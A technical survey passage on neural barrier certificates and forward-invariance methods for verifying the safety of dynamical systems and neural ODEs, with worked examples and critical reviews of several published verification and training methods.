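*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) states the third condition with ≤ instead of <, which is not enough to guarantee safety. For example, if dx/dt = 1 on a line and B = x³, the Lie derivative 3x² is zero at the only point where B is zero, so the weak inequality holds. Yet the state moves from −1 to 1 in two units of time, and B also rises from −1 to 1.

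Their verifier searches for states with B = 0 and Ḃ > 0, so as published it would accept this B. Their training rewards negative values of Ḃ, so the certificates it produces may well satisfy the strict condition that Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0, but the verifier doesn't check this. It would if it searched for states with B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0 instead.

The weak inequality is sufficient if the gradient of B is nonzero everywhere on the zero level and f is locally Lipschitz. This follows from a theorem that *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* takes from nonsmooth analysis: a closed set is forward invariant exactly when, at every boundary point, the velocity points into the set or along its boundary. Where the gradient is nonzero, those directions are the vectors v with ∇B · v ≤ 0. In the x³ example, the gradient is zero at the crossing point, so the inequality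 does not restrict the velocity there.

Another remedy is to require Ḃ ≤ 0 on a band around the zero level. Then b cannot become positive, because it would have to rise through the band, where its derivative is at most zero.

Some safe systems have only a weak certificate. Under dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁, every state circles the origin, so a state that starts within 0.5 of the origin never reaches a distance of 1. The function x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 has a Lie derivative of zero and proves this with the weak inequality. A strict certificate B can't exist, because the flow would carry the set where B ≤ 0 into its own interior and shrink its area, but a rotation preserves area.

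Requiring Ḃ to be strictly negative on the zero level set of B also helps with numerical error. When that set is closed and bounded, Ḃ stays below some fixed negative number on it, so a solver with a small enough tolerance can confirm the condition. If Ḃ reaches zero on the set, such a solver can't distinguish a valid certificate from an invalid one.

### A certificate for the small example

Take B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.81, whose zero level is the circle of radius 0.9. On the initial box, x₁² + x₂² is largest at the corners (0.8, ±0.1), where it equals 0.65, so B is at most −0.16. In the unsafe set, x₁ ≥ 0.95, so B is at least 0.9025 − 0.81 = 0.0925. The Lie derivative is

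Ḃ = 2x₁(−x₁ + 0.5 tanh x₂) + 2x₂(−x₂ − 0.5 tanh x₁) = −2(x₁² + x₂²) + x₁ tanh x₂ − x₂ tanh x₁.

Since tanh z equals z times a factor between 0 and 1, the last two terms together are x₁x₂ times the difference of two such factors. They add up to at most |x₁x₂|, which never exceeds half of x₁² + x₂². Therefore

Ḃ ≤ −1.5(x₁² + x₂²),

and on the circle Ḃ is at most −1.5 · 0.81 = −1.215. All three conditions hold. The disc of radius 0.9 is forward invariant, and the system is safe for ever.

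Any radius of at least 0.81 and below 0.95 would also work. The linear function B = x₁ − 0.9 would work too, and it turns the one-line proof from the first section into a certificate.

### The search as a loop between learner and verifier

For larger systems, a program has to find B. If f is a polynomial, sum-of-squares methods look for a polynomial B. Instead of requiring an expression to be nonnegative, they require it to be a sum of squares, which is a stronger condition but one that convex optimisation can handle. These methods do not apply directly to a vector field with tanh neurons, because it is not a polynomial.

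Peruffo and colleagues instead represent B by a small neural network and find its weights in a loop, which the tool FOSSIL implements:

1. The learner trains B on 500 or 1,000 sampled states. The loss penalises values of B with the wrong sign on samples from X₀ and U.
2. The verifier, an SMT solver, searches the whole domain for a state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If the solver proves that there is no such state, the loop ends. Otherwise the learner adds the violating state and a cloud of points around it to the samples, and trains again.

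The third condition, on the derivative, is difficult for both the learner and the solver. Samples almost never lie exactly on the zero level, so the learner uses those in a band around it. Training can then lower the loss by leaving no samples in the band at all. Peruffo and colleagues therefore stopped penalising samples in the band for a wrong sign of Ḃ and rewarded those with the right sign, so that keeping such samples in the band lowers the loss. The solver checks this condition last because it takes the most time.

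Soundness depends only on the solver's answer, so the training can be approximate. The loop isn't complete, because it may run forever without finding a certificate. Peruffo and colleagues used two solvers, Z3 and dReal. Z3 gives a definite answer on whether a violation exists but accepts only polynomial formulas. dReal, which uses the δ-complete procedures of Gao and colleagues, also handles exponentials and trigonometric functions. It may report a state that only nearly violates a condition, but this is harmless because the loop adds the state to the training samples.

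The loop found certificates for all eight test systems in at most eight rounds each. The systems have two to eight state variables, and none has a neural network as its vector field. On a laptop, training took between 9 and 96 seconds per system, and solving took between 0.01 and 75 seconds. Sum-of-squares software proposed certificates for five of the eight systems. Z3 confirmed one, refuted another, and timed out on the other three.

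The results in four, six and eight dimensions are weaker evidence than they look. The systems are linear, and the networks for B have only linear activations, so each certificate is a single hyperplane. In the six- and eight-dimensional problems, as the paper defines them, the unsafe ball also lies outside the domain, so a trajectory that stays in the domain could not reach it. In eight dimensions, the ball's centre is about 5.7 from the origin, while the domain has a radius of at most 4.

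### When the vector field contains a network

If f is a network, condition 3 involves the product of two networks, f and the gradient of B, and an SMT solver has to reason about the neurons of both at once. The closest case among these experiments is a steering problem from Zhao and colleagues. A car drives at constant speed and should follow a straight line. Its distance d from the line and its angle error θ obey

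dd/dt = sin θ, dθ/dt = −u,

where u is the output of a ReLU network with five hidden neurons. The vector field is thus part formula and part network. B is another network, with ten hidden neurons and a smoothed version of ReLU that has a derivative everywhere. Zhao and colleagues train the controller and B together on a grid of 256 by 256 states, then have an SMT solver check the conditions. A pure neural ODE would put a network in every component of f, usually a larger one than this.

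### Linear bounds on the Lie derivative

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, avoid the SMT solver. They work with control barrier functions, which certify that some choice of control input keeps the system safe. Without an input, and with the signs used here, their condition is

Ḃ(x) ≤ −αB(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0,

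for a constant α > 0. (They allow more general functions of B but use α = 1 in all their experiments.) Inside the safe set B may rise, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. A trajectory with b(0) < 0 satisfies b(t) ≤ b(0)e^(−αt), so b stays negative. The condition has to hold throughout the safe set, which is more than condition 3 asks, but the verifier doesn't have to locate the zero level. The certificate for the small example passes with α = 1, because Ḃ ≤ −1.5B − 1.215, which is below −B whenever B is at least −0.81.

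To check the condition, the verifier divides the domain into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). On each simplex, it computes linear lower and upper bounds for B, each component of B's gradient and each component of f. It bounds B by propagating bounds through the network layer by layer, and bounds the gradient with an extension of this technique. It bounds f the same way as B if f is a network, and uses a linear approximation with a bounded remainder if f is a formula.

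The products ∂B/∂xᵢ · fᵢ need one more step, because the product of two linear functions is not linear. Suppose p lies between p₋ and p₊, and q between q₋ and q₊. Then (p₊ − p)(q − q₋) is at least zero, and multiplying out gives

pq ≤ p₊q + q₋p − p₊q₋.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. This is a McCormick relaxation, and similar inequalities give a second upper bound and two lower bounds. The verifier substitutes the linear bounds for p and q and adds the products to get a linear upper bound on Ḃ over the simplex. A linear function on a simplex is largest at a corner, so the verifier only needs to evaluate the bound at the n + 1 corners.

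If the bound is too loose, the verifier uses the opposite bounds to test whether the simplex contains a violation. If this test is also inconclusive, it splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again. A graphics processor handles many simplices at once.

In the small example, the circle crosses the patch 0.85 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.95, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.1. There 2x₁ lies between 1.7 and 1.9, and dx₁/dt between −0.95 and −0.80, so the first product in Ḃ is at most −1.36. The second product is at most zero because x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ is decreasing. Constant bounds are therefore enough to show that Ḃ is negative on this patch. Linear bounds help where Ḃ is closer to zero, because they capture how both factors vary with the state.

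The table shows the results for six barrier networks with tanh activations. dReal checked the same trained networks where a comparison was possible.

| Neurons per hidden layer of B | Linear bounds: time | Regions examined | dReal: time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
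| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | not run |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not run |

The new method verified all six over the whole domain, on a desktop computer with an old graphics card. Where both methods finished, it was more than 300 times faster. The time depends less on the size of the network than on how finely the verifier has to divide the domain, and the last row is an extreme case. The test systems, which include a cart-pole and equations with exponential and trigonometric terms, are all given by explicit formulas. Vertovec and colleagues explain how to bound f when it is a neural network, but they don't test this.

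The cart-pole example also shows why the boundary of the domain matters. The domain limits the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, while the safe set restricts only the position. The formula that the verifier checks does not rule out trajectories that leave the domain by exceeding the angular speed limit. The certificate therefore covers only trajectories that stay within the other three limits, unless the certified set lies strictly inside those limits.

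### Barriers with ReLU neurons

A ReLU network has no gradient where a neuron switches on or off, so the Lie derivative is undefined there. Some earlier verifiers assigned the ReLU a derivative of 0 or 1 at the switch. The paper on ReLU barriers rejects this as lacking rigour and gives an exact condition instead.

A ReLU network divides the state space into polyhedra and is linear on each, with B(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ on the i-th. Consider the polyhedra that contain a piece of the zero level of full dimension n − 1, such as a line segment in the plane. The set where B ≤ 0 is forward invariant if and only if, on each of these pieces,

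wᵢ · f(x) ≤ 0.

The paper uses the opposite sign for B. The theorem assumes that the zero level is exactly the boundary between positive and negative values. A weak inequality is enough because wᵢ, the gradient on the piece, is not zero. The places where several polyhedra meet need no separate check. An earlier exact method did check them and had to consider up to 2ᵏ − 1 combinations where k polyhedra meet.

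The algorithm picks one initial and one unsafe state and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a polyhedron on the zero level. It then moves across shared faces to neighbouring polyhedra until it has listed all those on the zero level, which works if the zero level is connected. For a nonlinear system, an optimiser then searches each piece of the zero level for a point with wᵢ · f(x) > 0. Finding one shows that the certificate is false; otherwise, dReal tries to prove that no such point exists.

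The tests covered 24 trained barriers for systems with two, three, four and six states. The algorithm verified 17 and refuted seven. The earlier exact method verified five, all in two dimensions, and those results hold only if its optimiser found the true optimum every time.

Network size limits this method more in higher dimensions. In two dimensions, widening both hidden layers from 32 neurons to 96 multiplied the running time by 39. In six dimensions, going from 8 to 12 neurons per layer multiplied it by 89. The paper introduces its test systems as one linear and three nonlinear equations, not as neural ODEs, although the theorem covers any locally Lipschitz f.

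### Training until the loss is a proof

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, merge the learner and the verifier. An ordinary loss measures B at sampled points, so even a loss of zero proves nothing about the points in between. Their loss measures B on whole sets. At each training step, the program sends zonotopes through the network and adds three terms:

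- max(0, ε − the lower bound of B on U),
- max(0, the upper bound of B on X₀),
- the sum of max(0, ε + the upper bound of Ḃ) over a collection of zonotopes that covers the zero level.

Here ε is a small positive number that enforces the strict inequalities. The bounds hold for every state in the sets, so if the loss is zero, all three conditions hold and B is a certificate, with no separate verification step needed.

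The zero level of B moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to enclose it again at each step. It repeatedly splits the state space and discards the parts where the bounds on B exclude zero. On the remaining parts, it encloses the gradient of B and the values of f and multiplies the two enclosures.

The tests covered 13 problems with two to nine states, each with ten random initialisations of the network. Every run produced a certificate, and the average time per problem ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. The table compares the results on six of the problems with those of FOSSIL.

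| Dynamics | States | Set-based training: time | FOSSIL: time | FOSSIL: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 100% |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s | 70% |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 80% |
| Polynomial ("Darboux") | 2 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s | 90% |
| With exponential and sine terms | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 100% |
| Other non-polynomial | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 100% |

FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 problems, including the one with exponential and sine terms, where it was 190 times faster, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues call it consistently slower.

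The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each problem. In a separate experiment, Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried three networks with four settings for the enclosure of the zero level. On the four-dimensional linear system, a purely linear B always succeeded, while the deeper networks succeeded in 30 to 90 per cent of runs. On the problem with exponential and sine terms, the linear B never succeeded, and none of the twelve combinations succeeded in more than 90 per cent of runs. A user with a new system wouldn't know which combination to use, and couldn't tell from a failed run whether the network, the settings or the system was at fault.

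They argue that the method scales to high dimensions because the computation per training step grows only quadratically with the width of the network. But that computation is also proportional to the number of zonotopes on the zero level. For a curved surface in n dimensions, halving the width of the zonotopes multiplies their number by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. The high-dimensional experiments don't test this growth much, since even a hyperplane can certify the four-dimensional linear system.

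None of the 13 problems is presented as a neural ODE, but the method would extend to one fairly naturally, because the zonotope propagation that encloses B can also enclose a neural f.

### Certificates from sampled trajectories

All these checks need f itself. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, train B from recorded trajectories, for systems whose equations are unknown or imprecise. They keep the first two conditions and replace the third with

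Ḃ(x) < (inf_U B − sup_X₀ B)/T

along every trajectory up to time T. B may now rise, but over T units of time it can't rise by enough to get from its highest initial value to its lowest unsafe one. The proof therefore ends at T. In the small example, the gap is 0.0925 + 0.16 = 0.2525, so with T = 2 any B that rises by less than 0.126 per unit of time would do.

The guarantee is probabilistic. With confidence 1 − β, a new trajectory whose initial state is drawn at random from a fixed distribution violates the conditions with probability at most ε. The bound ε depends on the number of recorded trajectories and on how many of them the training algorithm used to determine B. The fewer it used, the smaller ε is.

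Recordings list states only at certain times, so the algorithm tightens the condition by a margin

d = t̄ · M_f (M_B L_f + M_f L_B).

Here t̄ is the longest gap between recorded times, M_f and M_B bound the norms of f and ∇B, and L_f and L_B are their Lipschitz constants. Between two recorded times, the state moves by at most t̄M_f, and the factor in brackets limits how much Ḃ changes per unit of distance. The experiments use estimated Lipschitz constants, so the guarantee between recorded times depends on those estimates, much as GoTube depends on its estimate of the stretching rate.

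The vector fields in the following two examples are not neural networks. For a two-dimensional model of a jet engine, 1,000 trajectories and about six minutes of computation gave ε = 0.015 with 99 per cent confidence. A rival method needed 257,149 pairs of successive states and 85 minutes, but its guarantee covers every trajectory with the same confidence. For a four-dimensional system, 100 trajectories gave ε = 0.21 with 99.999 per cent confidence, whereas the rival method would have needed at least 10¹⁹ samples.

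If all the sampled trajectories stay safe, the plain test on random initial states from the previous section gives smaller bounds without a barrier. At the same confidence levels, they are 0.5 per cent instead of 1.5 for the jet engine, and about 11 per cent instead of 21 for the four-dimensional system. The barrier does provide a function of the state, which Rickard and colleagues hope to use in designing controllers. But the weights of a neural ODE are known, so a developer who wants only a safety verdict has little reason to compute a barrier this way.

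### Barriers compared with reachable sets

Barrier certificates differ from most reachability tools mainly in that they prove safety for all time rather than over a finite horizon. They also have no time steps over which errors could build up, whereas Zhao and colleagues warn that the approximation error of reachable sets "may explode". Coogan's invariant box proves safety for all time by the same principle as a barrier, since the velocity points inwards along the box's boundary.

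A guarantee for all time is a disadvantage for a classifier, because a trajectory may pass harmlessly through a region where another label scores highest. No certificate B(x) exists in that case, since B would have to be positive on part of the trajectory. Letting B depend on time as well solves this problem. Condition 1 then applies at time 0 and condition 2 at time T, and ∂B/∂t + ∇B · f must be negative wherever B = 0 in between. The search gains a dimension, and the guarantee again covers only a finite horizon.

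The two approaches also depend on f in different regions. A reachability tool evaluates f only near the states that trajectories visit, but large initial sets make it imprecise. For a barrier, the initial set matters only in condition 1, so enlarging it adds almost no difficulty as long as it still fits inside the zero level. However, the barrier's condition on f must hold on the whole zero level, including parts that no trajectory from X₀ reaches. This could be a problem for a neural ODE trained on data, because its velocities may be arbitrary far from the data.

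Both barrier and reachability methods need more computation as the dimension grows. The largest system in the barrier experiments has nine states, and the zonotope and interval methods had difficulty with nonlinear networks of about that size. For linear ODE blocks, star sets handled thousands of states. None of the barrier experiments ran a reachability tool on the same problems, so there are no figures for comparing their speed directly.

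The two methods also give different information when they fail. When an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the tool can report where and when, and it can split the initial set or simulate trajectories from the suspicious part. A counterexample to a barrier is a state where the candidate B breaks a condition. It rules out that B but doesn't show whether the system is safe, since trajectories from X₀ may never pass through that state. When the whole search fails, the network may be too small, the training stuck or the solver too slow, or the system may be unsafe, and simulation is still the way to find out which.

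A certificate is easier to reuse because anyone can recheck B without repeating the search, and the same B proves safety for any initial set on which B ≤ 0 and any unsafe set on which B > 0. If a bounded disturbance acts on the system, condition 3 must hold for every value the disturbance can take.

### Hamilton–Jacobi value functions

The best possible barrier comes from optimal control. Choose a function ℓ that is at least zero exactly on the unsafe set, such as ℓ(x) = x₁ − 0.95 in the example, and define

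V(x) = sup { ℓ(φ(t, x)) : t ≥ 0 },

the worst value of ℓ on the trajectory from x. If V is negative on X₀, the system is safe. Along a trajectory V never rises, because as time passes there are fewer future states left to take the worst value from. V therefore satisfies the weak form of the barrier condition wherever it is differentiable. And where V is positive, the trajectory does enter the unsafe set, so no barrier could prove that state safe.

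With a finite horizon, V also depends on the current time t, and it solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

max { ℓ − V, ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f } = 0, with V(T, x) = ℓ(x).

The number of grid points needed to solve this equation grows exponentially with the dimension. A barrier certificate only has to satisfy inequalities, which many functions do, so a small network may be enough to represent one. However, the certificate proves a smaller set of states safe than solving the equation does.

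In the example, x₁ falls whenever it is at least 0.5, so V is x₁ − 0.95 there and below −0.45 elsewhere. Every state with x₁ < 0.95 is safe, whereas the circular barrier proves safety only for states within 0.9 of the origin.

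## Training a neural ODE to stay in a safe set

A barrier search looks for a function that fits a given vector field, but a developer can also start with the function and train the vector field to fit it. In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) first choose the kind of safe set, then train the network until the velocities on the set's boundary point inwards, and finally prove that they do.

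### Invariance with a margin

The systems have the form dx/dt = f(x, p), where p is anything that stays constant during a run, such as the mass of a robot or the pixels of an image. The safe set is the set of states with V(x) ≤ c, for some function V. It is forward invariant if V̇ = ∇V · f is at most zero wherever V(x) = c. This is the weak barrier condition for B = V − c, so the gradient of V must not vanish on the boundary.

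The set should also stay invariant when p differs slightly from its expected value. Let L_V be a bound on the norm of ∇V, and L_p a Lipschitz constant of f with respect to p. A change in p of size at most ε then changes V̇ by at most ε·L_V·L_p. It is therefore enough to check, at the expected p alone, that

V̇(x) ≤ −ε L_V L_p wherever V(x) = c.

In the small example, V = x₁² + x₂² and c = 0.81 give the disc of radius 0.9 from the previous section, and p consists of the two coefficients 0.5. On the circle, V̇ is at most −1.215 and the norm of ∇V is 1.8. Changing the coefficients by a vector of length ε changes the velocity by at most tanh(0.9)·ε, or about 0.72ε. The disc therefore stays invariant for every ε up to 1.215/(1.8 · 0.72), or about 0.94.

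### A loss on sampled states

Training minimises the average of

max{0, V̇(x) + κ(V(x))}

over sampled states, where κ is a function that is never negative and sets the desired margin. An earlier method, LyaNet, used the same kind of loss and drew the states uniformly. Huang and colleagues concentrate the samples where invariance depends on them, which in the control task means on the boundary of the set. They also keep the Lipschitz constants of f small, because a steep vector field needs a larger margin.

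A training loss of zero does not certify safety, as Huang and colleagues say, and the same is true for a barrier trained on samples. A loss of zero does amount to a proof with the set-based loss of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, but that loss is used to train a barrier for fixed dynamics, not the dynamics themselves.

### From samples to the whole boundary

Samples can become a proof if something limits how much V̇ changes between them. On the circle in the example,

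V̇ = −1.62 + x₁ tanh x₂ − x₂ tanh x₁,

which equals −1.62 at the four points where the circle crosses the axes. Inside the disc, the last two terms together change by at most 0.9 per unit of distance. No point on the circle is more than 0.69 from the nearest of the four points, so V̇ is at most −1.62 + 0.62 = −1.0 everywhere on it. Four evaluations prove that the disc is invariant.

FI-ODE does this for any ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c in n dimensions. It lays a grid of spacing r over the space and keeps the grid points where xᵀPx lies between

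(√c − ½r√(nλ))² and (√c + ½r√(nλ))²,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. Huang and colleagues prove that every boundary point then lies within r/2 of a kept point in each coordinate. Cubes of side r around the kept points therefore cover the boundary. A bound-propagation tool called CROWN computes an upper bound on V̇ over each cube, and if all these bounds are negative, the condition holds on the whole boundary. No sampling assumption remains in the proof.

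### A balancing vehicle

The control experiment uses a planar segway, an unstable balancing vehicle whose three states are its tilt, speed and tilt rate. The vehicle follows known equations, and a three-layer network controls it. Training adjusts the network together with the matrix P, which defines the safe set as the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 0.15. Each physical parameter may differ from its nominal value by up to 2 per cent. CROWN bounds V̇ jointly over the cube and the range of parameters, so L_p is not needed.

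The table shows how many of 1,000 trajectories stayed in the set. An optimiser chose the initial states to make violations as likely as possible, and for the third column it chose the parameters the same way.

| Controller | Stayed inside, nominal parameters | Stayed inside, adversarial parameters | Certified, nominal | Certified, ±2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust linear regulator | 96.2% | 92.8% | no | no |
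| Robust MBP, an earlier learned controller | 94.3% | 93.6% | no | no |
| Ordinary training | 58.0% | 50.4% | no | no |
| LyaNet | 90.2% | 52.6% | no | no |
| LyaNet with boundary sampling | 100% | 68.9% | yes | no |
| LyaNet with adversarial training | 100% | 97.8% | yes | no |
| FI-ODE (both additions) | 100% | 100% | yes | yes |

The percentages are measurements, while the two certificates in the last row cover every state in the ellipsoid for all time. The stronger certificate also covers every combination of parameters in the range. Wherever certification failed, the simulations also found trajectories that left the set, so loose bounds seem to have had little effect on the verifier's results. This is encouraging for a system with three state variables, but a grid would need far more points for a machine with many joints.

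### Classifiers that never change their minds

In the image classifiers of the earlier sections, the picture determines the initial state. In FI-ODE it enters as the parameter p, and every run starts from the same state. The state has one coordinate per label, and the coordinates are nonnegative and add up to 1. For the correct label y, Huang and colleagues use

V(x) = 1 − (x_y − max over j ≠ y of x_j),

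which is at most 1 exactly when y scores at least as high as every other label. All labels tie at the start, so the initial state lies on the boundary of the safe set, and V̇ must be strictly negative there to break the tie. Where several rivals tie for the highest score, V has no gradient, and y must gain on each of them.

The coordinates have to keep adding up to 1. At each state, a small optimisation problem replaces the network's velocity v̂ by the closest velocity v that satisfies

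v₁ + … + vₙ = 0 and vᵢ ≥ −α(xᵢ),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The second condition stops a coordinate from falling below zero. This problem always has a solution, because v = 0 satisfies both conditions.

The network uses orthogonal layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs, so L_p is 1. The gradient of V has norm √2. To certify an image against changes of Euclidean length 0.141, the verifier must therefore show that V̇ ≤ −0.2 on the whole decision boundary. It covers that boundary with points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/N, and every boundary point is within 1/N of one of them in each coordinate.

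The perturbation sizes below are Euclidean lengths over the whole image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On MNIST, a perturbation of size 0.1 could change all 784 pixels by about 0.9 each on a scale of 0 to 255. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The monDEQ baselines are equilibrium networks, which output the solution of a fixed-point equation.

| Dataset and size | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
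|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | monDEQ, Lipschitz bound | 95.60% | 94.42% | 83.09% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | monDEQ, semialgebraic (100 images) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | FI-ODE | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | monDEQ, Lipschitz bound | 95.60% | 93.09% | 50.56% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | FI-ODE | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | monDEQ, Lipschitz bound | 66.66% | 50.51% | under 7.37% |
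| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Neural ODE without Lyapunov loss | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LyaNet, Lipschitz restriction | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LyaNet, new sampling only | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

These results date from 2022 and 2023, and Huang and colleagues compared them only with other ODE-based and equilibrium models. They claim the strongest overall certified robustness among these models without accounting for the semialgebraic method's higher score on MNIST, although that method took 1,350 seconds per image and ran on only 100 images. Other certified training methods use a solver's discrete steps instead of the exact equation, so their certificates apply to the discretized model.

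The model trained with the new sampling but without the Lipschitz restriction had the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and resisted attacks best, yet the verifier couldn't certify any of its images. In an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues put the global Lipschitz bound of unrestricted dynamics at around 10⁸, which makes the required margin meaningless. The verifier's failure to certify an image therefore doesn't mean the image was vulnerable. The model trained with the restriction but without the new sampling had a certified rate of 41.43 per cent. Adding the sampling raised that rate by less than one point and clean accuracy by five points.

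That version also gives the cost of the check on CIFAR-10. The times appear to be per image.

| N | Points on the boundary | Method of bounding | Time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 367,000 | Lipschitz constant | 1.03 s | 0% |
| 30 | 5.5 million | Lipschitz constant | 1.37 s | 27.40% |
| 40 | 41.3 million | Lipschitz constant | 2.8 s | 33.46% |
| 40 | 41.3 million | CROWN | 240 s | 42.27% |

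The CROWN figure is safer to rely on because the other rows depend on f having a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the state. The network meets this condition, but the corrected velocity may not. Where the correction holds the velocity at its lower limit −α(xᵢ), the velocity changes with xᵢ at the slope of α, which is about 2 in these experiments. For the CROWN result, Huang and colleagues derive separate interval bounds for the correction step.

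### What the network gives up

The last two rows for CIFAR-10 show that restricting the Lipschitz constant lowered clean accuracy from 82.83 to 78.34 per cent and accuracy under attack by about seven points, but made it possible to certify 42 per cent of the images.

Invariance is also a stricter requirement than robustness. The correct label must have the highest score throughout the run, and, as with any barrier, the velocity condition must hold even at states the image's trajectory never reaches. A robust image can therefore fail the condition because of velocities at those states. Such images probably account for some of the 25-point gap between attacked and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the rest are probably images that a stronger attack would break or tighter bounds would certify.

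A strict margin also limits which dynamics the network can represent. Like a strict barrier certificate, it rules out flows that preserve volume, so a neural ODE trained this way can't model a frictionless pendulum. If the safe set is convex, closed and bounded, as an ellipsoid is, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that the set also contains an equilibrium. This suits a vehicle that should balance upright, but not a process that never comes to rest.

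### Correcting the weights during a run

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, leave the trained network alone wherever it already behaves and change its weights slightly where it does not. They write the specification as h(x) ≥ 0, so h has the opposite sign to a barrier B, and require

∇h(x) · f(x) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

along the trajectory, where α is increasing and α(0) = 0. This inequality restricts the velocity, but the velocity depends on the weights. If the last layer is linear, the velocity is θz plus terms that stay fixed, where z is the vector of selected hidden neurons and θ the matrix of their outgoing weights. The inequality is then linear in θ. Xiao and colleagues call this step invariance propagation, because it turns a condition on the output into a condition on the parameters.

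At each step of the numerical solver, the program looks for the θ closest to the trained weights that satisfies the inequality. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. With one specification it has an explicit solution: if the trained weights miss the inequality by s, the program adds

s ∇h zᵀ / (‖∇h‖² ‖z‖²)

to them. If they already satisfy it, nothing changes.

Suppose again that states with x₂ ≤ −0.11 are unsafe in the small example, and let the program adjust the coefficient w in dx₂/dt = −x₂ − w tanh x₁, whose trained value is 0.5. With h = x₂ + 0.11 and α(h) = h, the inequality becomes w ≤ 0.11/tanh x₁. At the starting point (0.7, 0), this reduces w to 0.18, long before the trajectory gets close to the unsafe states. With α(h) = 10h, w can stay at 0.5 until x₂ has fallen to about −0.10. When x₂ reaches −0.11 in the uncorrected run, x₁ is about 0.33, and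 w has to be at most 0.35. The choice of α determines how early and how strongly the correction acts, and Xiao and colleagues also offer a way to train α.

The inequality is no longer linear in the weights when they belong to a hidden layer, so Xiao and colleagues control how fast the weights change instead of setting them directly. They treat the weights as additional states with dθ/dt = u, differentiate the specification a second time, and obtain an inequality that is linear in u. A further term pulls the weights back towards their trained values. In either version, an external input, such as a sensor signal, can replace the weights.

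The computation needed to solve the program grows with the cube of the number of variables. On a spiral with two forbidden discs, adjusting six output weights took a little more than twice as long as the plain neural ODE, and adjusting 100 hidden weights took 19 times as long. In these runs, every corrected version stayed outside the discs, while the plain model entered one.

Xiao and colleagues also modelled two simulated walking robots with 17 state variables and imposed 34 limits taken from the ranges in the data. The plain neural ODE violated the limits, and the corrected one met them. The corrected model's mean squared error was 1.06 on one robot, the same as the plain model's, and 2.13 on the other, compared with 2.17 for the plain model. Enforcing invariance did not reduce accuracy here, but the limits came from the same data as the targets, so meeting the limits was unlikely to conflict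 with fitting the targets. In 100 tests of a simulated car with noisy distance sensors, the corrected controller kept a positive safety margin and followed the reference path more closely than the plain neural ODE.

### When the correction has no solution

Under the theorem, a trajectory that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 if the inequality holds at all later times. In their appendix, Xiao and colleagues argue that suitable weights always exist because the weights are "usually unconstrained". Whether this lack of constraints is enough depends on which weights the program can change.

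Changing all the outgoing weights of the selected neurons can produce any velocity, including zero, if at least one of these neurons has a nonzero output. Zero velocity satisfies every fixed specification at once, because α(h) is never negative in the safe set. The problem therefore has a solution even with many specifications, although that solution may be to stop the model.

The argument fails in several situations. If all the selected neurons output zero, changing their weights has no effect, and if their outputs are small, the correction becomes very large. If the program can change only some of the outgoing weights, those weights may not affect the part of the velocity that needs correcting. In the example, if it could adjust only the coefficient in the equation for x₁, no solution would exist at x₁ = 0.33 and x₂ = −0.11, because dx₂/dt is about −0.05 there whatever that coefficient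 is. Xiao and colleagues warn that the chosen parameters must be able to change every output. When the program adjusts a motor command instead of a weight, physical limits can rule out the required velocity. Standing still may also be unsafe if an obstacle moves.

The hidden-layer version has a further exception, acknowledged in the appendix. If the trajectory starts exactly on the boundary with an outward velocity, it leaves the safe set at once because the weights can't change quickly enough.

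Even when every program has a solution, the algorithm enforces the inequality only at the solver's steps, while the theorem needs it at all times. With α(h) = 10h and a linear h, one Euler step of length τ guarantees only that the new h is at least (1 − 10τ) times the old one. That keeps h nonnegative for τ up to 0.1, but a longer step can make it negative. Xiao and colleagues state that their method guarantees safety between samples, but the theorem contains no condition on the step length. Their proof applies to an ideal system that is corrected continuously, and the method does not check in advance that a correction exists at every state a run might reach.

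### The score margin as a barrier

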